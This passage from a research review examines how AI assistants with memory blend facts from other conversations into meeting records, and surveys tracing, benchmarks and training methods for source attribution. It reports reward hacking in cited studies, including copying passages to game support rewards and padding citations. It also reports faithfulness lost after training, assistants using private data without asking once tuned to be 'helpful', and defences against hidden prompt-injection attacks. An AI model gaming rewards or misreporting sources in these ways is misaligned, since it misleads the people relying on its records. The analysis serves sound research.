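After a swap test shows that memory changed the record, the developer still has to find which part of the system allowed the figure into it. Deng and colleagues built MemTrace for this kind of search. It represents a memory system's work as a graph that links each piece of text to the operations that produced or used it. The root cause is the earliest faulty operation whose correction would have led to the right answer, assuming that every later step worked perfectly.

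Finding the operation that caused a failure is difficult to automate. On 160 failures that annotators had traced by hand, the best version of MemTrace, using GPT-5.4, identified it in 46.25% of cases. The same model identified it in 18.75% when given the whole log at once. On a subset of three memory systems, one version improved from 44.17% to 58.33% when it also received the relevant source messages and a description of the system.

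Even imperfect tracing helped with repairs. The prompt changes that raised Mem0's score relied on it, and when Deng and colleagues let the software rewrite prompts without tracing, the score fell from 59.08% to 44.73%.

For the blended record, the graph could show €40,000 passing from the May chat to a memory entry, then to the search results and the record. But it wouldn't identify which operation was at fault. Storing the budget was reasonable, and a similarity search is supposed to find a budget when a call mentions one. The developer first has to decide whether the rule is to keep such entries from reaching the writer or to keep the writer from using them.

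To help confirm where the figure came from, the tester can also remove only the May entry from the search results and have the model write the record again several times. If €40,000 appears no more often than in the no-memory condition, the figure came through that entry. If it remains common, the prompt probably contains another copy.

### Benchmarks for meetings and group conversations

No published benchmark appears to give a model both an event to write up and persistent memories from other events, then test whether the model keeps the two separate in the record. Existing benchmarks each cover only half of this problem.

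*Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (2026) compares AI summaries with reference facts from each meeting. Additions unsupported by those facts were the main accuracy fault, ahead of direct contradictions, and omissions were the main coverage fault. The evaluator found 2,200 missing points in 680 evaluations, or about three in each. The fault counts don't show where the unsupported additions came from.

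*Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* includes an evaluation method called P-MESA, which checks whether a summary suits a particular reader. It identified errors with at least 89% balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to cases with and without an error. P-MESA is close to what a test of blending needs, but a summary can suit its reader because it fills in a figure the speakers left out.

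Several memory benchmarks use conversations between more than two people. *GroupMemBench* (2026) requires a system to connect each fact with the person who said it. *Beyond Dyadic Memory* (2026) has 1,527 questions about 176 group sessions spoken by synthetic voices. *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026) describes a memory system that keeps the original messages with their speakers' names, which would help prevent one kind of blending, attributing words to the wrong person. But these benchmarks, too, test systems with questions instead of having them write a record.

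The closest match is CrossMeet, a benchmark in *EvoWiki* (2026). It follows decisions and roles through sequences of meetings in two languages. To answer its questions, a system must combine evidence from several meetings, for example to work out who is responsible for a task after a series of changes. Writing a record of one meeting requires the opposite skill, because the record must leave out anything established only in the other meetings.

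Researchers could build the missing benchmark from existing meeting transcripts. They could find vague references such as "the budget", plant a memory that supplies a value for each, and run the three conditions of the swap test. If the meetings were public, a model may have learned the real figure in training. The no-memory condition would reveal some of these cases, but newly written transcripts would be safer.

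## Training models to attribute what they write

If an assistant fails the swap test, its developer can keep memories away from the record writer or train the model to handle its sources better. Research on this training covers three skills, and a model can have one without the others.

| Skill | What the model learns | Would it keep €40,000 out of the record of 3 June? |
|---|---|---|
| Citing support | To point to a passage that supports a statement | No, because the May chat supports the figure |
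| Following supplied text | To rely on the prompt over its general knowledge | No, because the memory is in the prompt too |
| Telling supplied sources apart | To recognise which text a statement came from | Yes, if the model also learns that a record may use only the event |

Most published methods teach models to cite or follow the text, but a method for teaching them to tell sources apart would probably borrow from these.

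### Early work on citing sources

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes GopherCite, a system that supports its answers with quotations. Software checks that each quotation matches its source word for word, and people judge whether it supports the answer. A reward model trained to predict those judgements helps choose among answers and guides *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. GopherCite can also decline to answer when its confidence is low.

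Source-aware training teaches a model to name the documents behind knowledge stored in its weights. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) further trained a model on 100,000 documents about fictional people, each with an identifier inserted. They then used some of the documents to teach the model to answer questions and name the document each answer came from, and tested it on the rest.

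Khalifa and colleagues had an early problem that resembles blending. Developers usually pack several documents into one training sequence to save computing time. This led the model to associate a document's identifier with facts from neighbouring documents, which severely hurt attribution. They solved the problem by preventing the model from attending to one document while processing another. The equivalent for a call record would be to prevent the model from using the memories at all while it writes the record, which event-first drafting does more simply.

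### SelfCite: removing the cited text

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, found a way to score citations without human judges. If a citation is right, the model should find its statement less likely when the cited text is missing, and about as likely as before when the cited text is all it has. Let C be the whole context, K the cited passages and r the statement. The two tests are

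drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without K)

hold = log p(r | K) − log p(r | C)

and the reward is their sum, in which log p(r | C) cancels out:

reward = log p(r | K) − log p(r | C without K)

Suppose the model writes "Priya said the team would keep to the budget" and cites her remark, line 112 of the transcript. Suppose also that the sentence has a probability of 0.25 given the full context, 0.2 given line 112 alone and 0.002 given the context without line 112. With these invented numbers, the drop is 4.8, the hold is −0.2 and the reward is 4.6. The table compares this citation with three ways of citing a blended sentence.

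| Statement | Cited passages | Probability with only these | Probability without these | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya said the team would keep to the budget | Line 112 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 4.6 |
| The team confirmed €40,000 | Line 112 | 0.001 | 0.02 | −3.0 |
| The team confirmed €40,000 | May chat | 0.02 | 0.001 | 3.0 |
| The team confirmed €40,000 | Both | 0.08 | 0.0001 | 6.7 |

Under SelfCite, a false sentence that blends two passages scores best when it cites both. That citation is accurate, since the two passages together led the model to write the sentence. But SelfCite can't teach the model to leave the sentence out, because the method only compares different citations for the same statement.

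An honest citation would still help. If the model is allowed to cite anything in its prompt, ordinary software can flag every sentence in the record that cites something other than the transcript. A model limited to the transcript might cite line 112 as the source of the €40,000, which would hide the problem.

Chuang and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that could already cite sentences. They scored its citations with F1, which measures both whether the citations support the statement and whether each cited passage is relevant. Sampling ten citations per statement and keeping the one with the highest reward raised the average F1 from 73.8 to 77.5. Training the model on pairs of better and worse citations instead raised it to 77.9, and doing both raised it to 79.1. On summaries of government reports, the task closest to writing a record, the two methods together raised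 F1 from 84.5 to 89.2.

In one failed variant, the best citations tended to be slightly longer, so the model learned to cite more text, and F1 on one set of questions fell from 64.1 to 60.5. When the researchers padded the shorter rejected citations to remove the difference in length, F1 rose to 71.5 instead. In another failed variant, they created bad examples by shifting citations at random, and F1 fell to about 42. They attribute this to the random errors being unlike the model's own. A training set for event records should therefore take its bad examples from blended records that models have actually written.

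### Following the text in the prompt

In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer from a supplied passage rather than from what they had learned earlier. They used GPT-4o to turn facts from the database Wikidata into 10,000 questions, with passages to use in answering them. Some passages were deliberately false. If a passage gave France as Super Mario's country of origin, for instance, the correct answer would be France.

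Si and colleagues trained the model with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question and those that score above the group's average become more likely. Rewarding only short, exact answers made models copy phrases and lose the ability to write at length. They therefore had the model write a long answer too, and rewarded that answer if the model could work out the short one from it alone. A third reward covered the format. Across 11 tasks, the method raised the overall score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 22.6%.

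This kind of training should make a model less likely to fill a call record with general knowledge, such as the supplier's duties under data protection law. It might not help with the May budget and could make things worse, since a model trained to rely on its prompt is likely to rely on a memory there too. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training with a similar gap. Some tasks pair a single document with a request for a long text, and a judge rewards faithfulness to the document, so the model never has to choose between sources.

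Other training can reduce faithfulness. In *GRACE* (2026), rewarding a 1.7-billion-parameter model only for correct answers improved its answers but lowered the faithfulness of its reasoning from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for each faithful step improved both. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes alignment training that leads models to write summaries that depart from the source without any indication.

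That study also describes a way to find which stage of training is responsible. The researchers generate a fixed set of faithful and unfaithful summaries, then check which ones the model assigns higher probability to at each checkpoint saved during training. A developer could do the same with a faithful and a blended record of the 3 June call.

### Marking sources inside the model

Headings and tags mark sources in the text of a prompt. A developer with access to the model can also mark them in the embeddings, the numbers the model converts tokens into. Normally, a token's embedding is the same whatever its source, so, as *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) points out, it doesn't show whether the token came from a trusted source. For example, "€40,000" gets the same embedding in a transcript as in a memory, and the model has to work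 out the difference from the surrounding text.

*Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) adds a second set of numbers, which the model learns for each type of text:

input = embedding of the token + embedding of its segment

The segments are system instructions, user messages, data and the model's own output. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) extends the idea so that the shift can also vary from token to token.

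Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the embeddings of data instead. They split each embedding into pairs of numbers and turn every pair by 90 degrees, so that

(a, b) becomes (−b, a)

and a pair such as (0.6, 0.2) becomes (−0.2, 0.6). Instructions stay as they are. The rotation adds nothing for the model to learn, but the model needs some further training to get used to it.

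The separation score measures whether a model follows a stray instruction when it is placed among the instructions and ignores it when it is placed in the data. The rotation raised this score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points, compared with models that had only text markers and a prompt explaining them. Learned segment embeddings gave no consistent improvement. The average success rate of one set of attacks hidden in text fell from 14.7% to 4.9% with the rotation.

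This would not be enough for a record of the 3 June call, because the transcript and the memories are both data and would get the same rotation. Zverev and colleagues note that further rotations could mark more types of text but leave this to future work. Even then, a mark would only make the sources easier to distinguish, and the model would still have to learn that a record may report what is in the transcript but not what is in the memories. The software must also identify each part of the input before the model reads it. That is easy when a meeting tool supplies the transcript, but harder when a user pastes it into a chat with their own comments.

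### Training on event records and on memory use

Jhaveri and colleagues have trained a model to write event records. In *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the model receives a conversation between a doctor and a patient and writes three versions of the visit note. GPT-4o extracts claims from each note and compares them with claims from the conversation, which is the only source of truth. The reward combines *precision*, the share of the note's claims that the conversation supports, and *recall*, the share of the conversation's claims that the note covers:

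reward = 10 × 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Training raised precision from 0.84 to 0.90 and recall from 0.65 to 0.69. The evaluation used the same scoring tool as the training, so some of the gain may come from the model learning to score well on that tool. When GPT-5 compared notes from the two models on a second dataset, it rated the trained model's notes higher for completeness and brevity but almost the same for factuality.

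*Beyond Overlap Metrics* (2026) also uses GRPO, for summaries of conversations among several people. Its reward covers factual faithfulness, key information, conciseness and "implicit inference". Anyone training a model to write records would have to define implicit inference narrowly, or the model might earn points for concluding that Omar will own the migration.

Neither method gives the model memories from other conversations, and work on memory doesn't involve records. *MemFold* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning has so far mostly taught systems what to store, what to retrieve and how to allocate limited memory.

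*Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback* (Ji, Chen et al., 2026), for example, describes a system trained to choose which facts to keep for each user. A fact counts as worth keeping if the assistant later retrieves it and uses it in a reply. By that measure, blending €40,000 into the June record would make the May entry look more valuable.

*MemoProAgent* (2026) comes closer to teaching restraint. It describes an assistant that observes the user's surroundings and decides when to bring up a memory. A gate first checks whether a memory justifies interrupting, not just whether it is relevant. The part that writes the message is trained with reinforcement learning. On clips where the assistant should have stayed silent, it spoke 15.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% or 84.0% for ordinary retrieval, depending on how the clips were delivered. But this assistant is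 supposed to use the memory when it speaks, while an assistant writing a record must keep writing and leave the memory out.

No published study appears to train a model to write event records with memories from other events in its prompt.

### A paired training set

Such a study could pair one transcript with several memory stores. The target record of the call would be the same in every example, and only the notes outside that record would change. For the call of 3 June, the record would always read, "Priya said the team would keep to the budget (figure not stated). Lena said someone needed to own the migration; nobody took it on."

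| Request | Memory store | Event record | Text outside the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | Empty | Target record | None |
| Record only | €40,000, from a chat on 12 May | Target record | None |
| Record with background | €40,000, from a chat on 12 May | Target record | A note giving €40,000, Finance as the origin and the date |
| Record with background | €55,000, from a chat on 12 May | Target record | The same note with €55,000 |
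| Record with background | Omar ran the last migration | Target record | None |
| Briefing for the next call | All three original memories | None | Advice that uses all three |

If E is the event evidence, Mₖ a memory store, R the target record and Nₖ the right notes for that store, training on the record requests maximises the sum over all stores of

log p(R | E, Mₖ) + log p(Nₖ | E, Mₖ, R)

R has no subscript because it never changes. The second term and the briefing examples each encourage the model to read its memories.

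The set also needs transcripts in which someone states a figure, because if every target contained "figure not stated", the model could learn to leave out all budgets. In one transcript, Priya would say "€35,000" while the memory still held €40,000, and the record would have to give €35,000.

Existing methods would help to build the set. *MedSynth* (2025) starts with a medical note, has a model write a matching conversation, and has a second model check that the conversation covers everything in the note. For call records, the second model would also have to check that the conversation never mentions the figure planted in memory. *ConMem* generates pairs of replies under identical instructions, one with a given memory and one without it.

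For each memory, Ning and colleagues have a model imagine tasks where the memory should affect the answer and tasks where it shouldn't. They use these lists to guide prompts, but the lists could also supply requests for training.

Preference training needs a blended record to compare with each faithful one. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) uses pairs of summaries with similar wording but different facts, so the model learns from the facts rather than the style. It also drops pairs on which its automatic measures conflict strongly.

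Finally, some subjects should appear only in the test. *Tell Me What To Learn* (2026), which trains a memory to learn or ignore preferences as instructed, reserves ten topics for testing. A model trained on hosting budgets should also be able to keep an old salary figure out of the record of a job interview.

### Rewards that teach the wrong habit

The simplest reward for this task would penalize any output that contains something from memory. That would teach the model to ignore memory everywhere, so the set includes examples where memory is necessary.

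Rewarding support alone fails in a different way. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages and rewarded the share of sentences that the passages supported. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B.

| Training | Supported sentences | Text copied from the passages | Average length | Questions declined | Match with correct answers |
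|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 words | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward for support | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 words | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Reward for support, penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 words | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Copying pays because a copied sentence nearly always has support. If ρ is the share of copied sentences, and s₁ and s₂ are the shares of copied and newly written sentences with support, then

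reward = s₂ + ρ × (s₁ − s₂)

In one dataset with human labels, 98.1% of copied sentences had support, compared with 87.8% of newly written ones. If a model is rewarded for the share of its sentences that have support, copying 70% of them instead of 40% would raise the reward from about 0.92 to 0.95 without making the sentences it writes itself more reliable. A model trained this way could reduce the record of a call to two quotations.

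Pham and colleagues score each sentence separately. A sentence gets credit only if the model wrote it itself, it says more than the question does, and the passages support it. Training then compares it with all the other sentences the model wrote for that question. Across four models and five datasets, this lowered the error rate of newly written sentences by a median of 38% and produced 46% more supported ones. Someone training a model to write records would have to give credit for short quotations with a speaker's name, because exact words matter in a record, and count only the transcript as support.

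The second change also matters for citations. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to write long research reports, includes a reward for citations that exist and support their claims. Like Agent Zero Memory's citation lock, this reward would accept a true citation to the wrong event, such as citing the May chat for the €40,000.

*ATTRICITE* (2026) is stricter about citing the right source. It trains a 4-billion-parameter model to find the paper that a scientific passage cites, with an all-or-nothing reward for its final choice. A reward for records could likewise give credit only when the cited passage comes from the right conversation. A reward for citations alone also doesn't measure whether a record covers what matters. In an example from *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model cited a document containing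 the answer, "Rob Davies", but wrote about a government department and never gave the name.

Using a language model as the judge introduces another bias, toward answers that use memory. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared answers to their own questions, written with and without their memories. They preferred the answer with memory in 45.0% of the clear-cut comparisons, while a GPT-5.2 judge chose it in 67.2% and an existing reward model in 81.1%. Training on either one's choices would push a model to use memory more than people want.

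The researchers built a reward model that predicted 72.8% of the choices, but they haven't yet used it to train an assistant. Its two strongest predictors were extra headings and greater length. Even predicting readers' taste perfectly wouldn't be enough for records, because many readers would like the version with the budget figure filled in.

The reward also can't easily detect from a single record whether a figure came from memory. Abbas and colleagues tried several ways to infer the origin of a cited value from a model's probabilities, but concluded that it was necessary to change the source, ask again and compare the answers. The paired set allows this comparison during training, since the model can write up the same call with each memory store and lose points when its account of the call changes.

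### Helpful training that weakens judgement about memory

Later training can undo such gains, even when that training has nothing to do with records. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on 3,000 invented requests to an office assistant. Each request had two replies. In the "control" reply, the assistant asks before using information from elsewhere, such as emails or files. In the "helpful" reply, it decides for itself what is relevant and uses it.

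They then tested the models on PrivacyLens, a set of 493 situations in which an assistant has to decide whether to share something private. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

| Model | Before | After "helpful" training | After "control" training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.1 | 5.6 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.5 | 50.5 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.3 | 11.9 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.2 | 1.6 | 82.6 |
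| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.5 | 39.6 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.4 | 24.6 | 62.0 |

Goel and colleagues write that the control models lost less than 1.5%, but three of the six lost between 10 and 16 points. Fine-tuning itself therefore seems to have caused some of the loss, though much less than the "helpful" replies did.

The size of the collapse also needs some caution. The test asks a yes-or-no question about whether sharing is acceptable, so a model that had just become more likely to say yes would score close to zero. When the models had to write messages from stored memories in CIMemories, accuracy fell by 15% on average, which is a better guide to what might happen with call records.

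It is also debatable how harmless the "helpful" replies were, because they were generated with a prompt for a response that "crosses boundaries" while seeming helpful. The results from ordinary datasets are more convincing. Training on empathetic conversations lowered PrivacyLens scores by 24.3% for GPT-4o mini and 20.4% for GPT-4.1 mini, and customer-support conversations lowered them by 17.1% and 18.9%. Even code that printed its internal variables had a similar effect, while school maths problems had almost none. Scores for general safety and common sense barely fell after training on the conversations, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the problem.

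In GPT-4o mini, removing the 10% of examples that pushed the model furthest from private behaviour reduced the loss on the empathetic data from 24.3% to 14.9%, and replacing half of the "helpful" replies with control replies reduced the loss from 98.1% to 65.0%. Training can also improve this kind of judgement. In *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), training on about 700 invented examples was enough to substantially reduce inappropriate sharing on PrivacyLens while keeping the model useful.

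The briefing examples in the paired set reward the same initiative as Goel and colleagues' "helpful" replies, so they could make the model less restrained when it writes records. Mixing them with record requests for the same calls should limit this effect, but the mixing experiment suggests it may not prevent it. Developers should therefore repeat the swap test after every round of fine-tuning, including rounds meant only to make the assistant friendlier or better at customer support.
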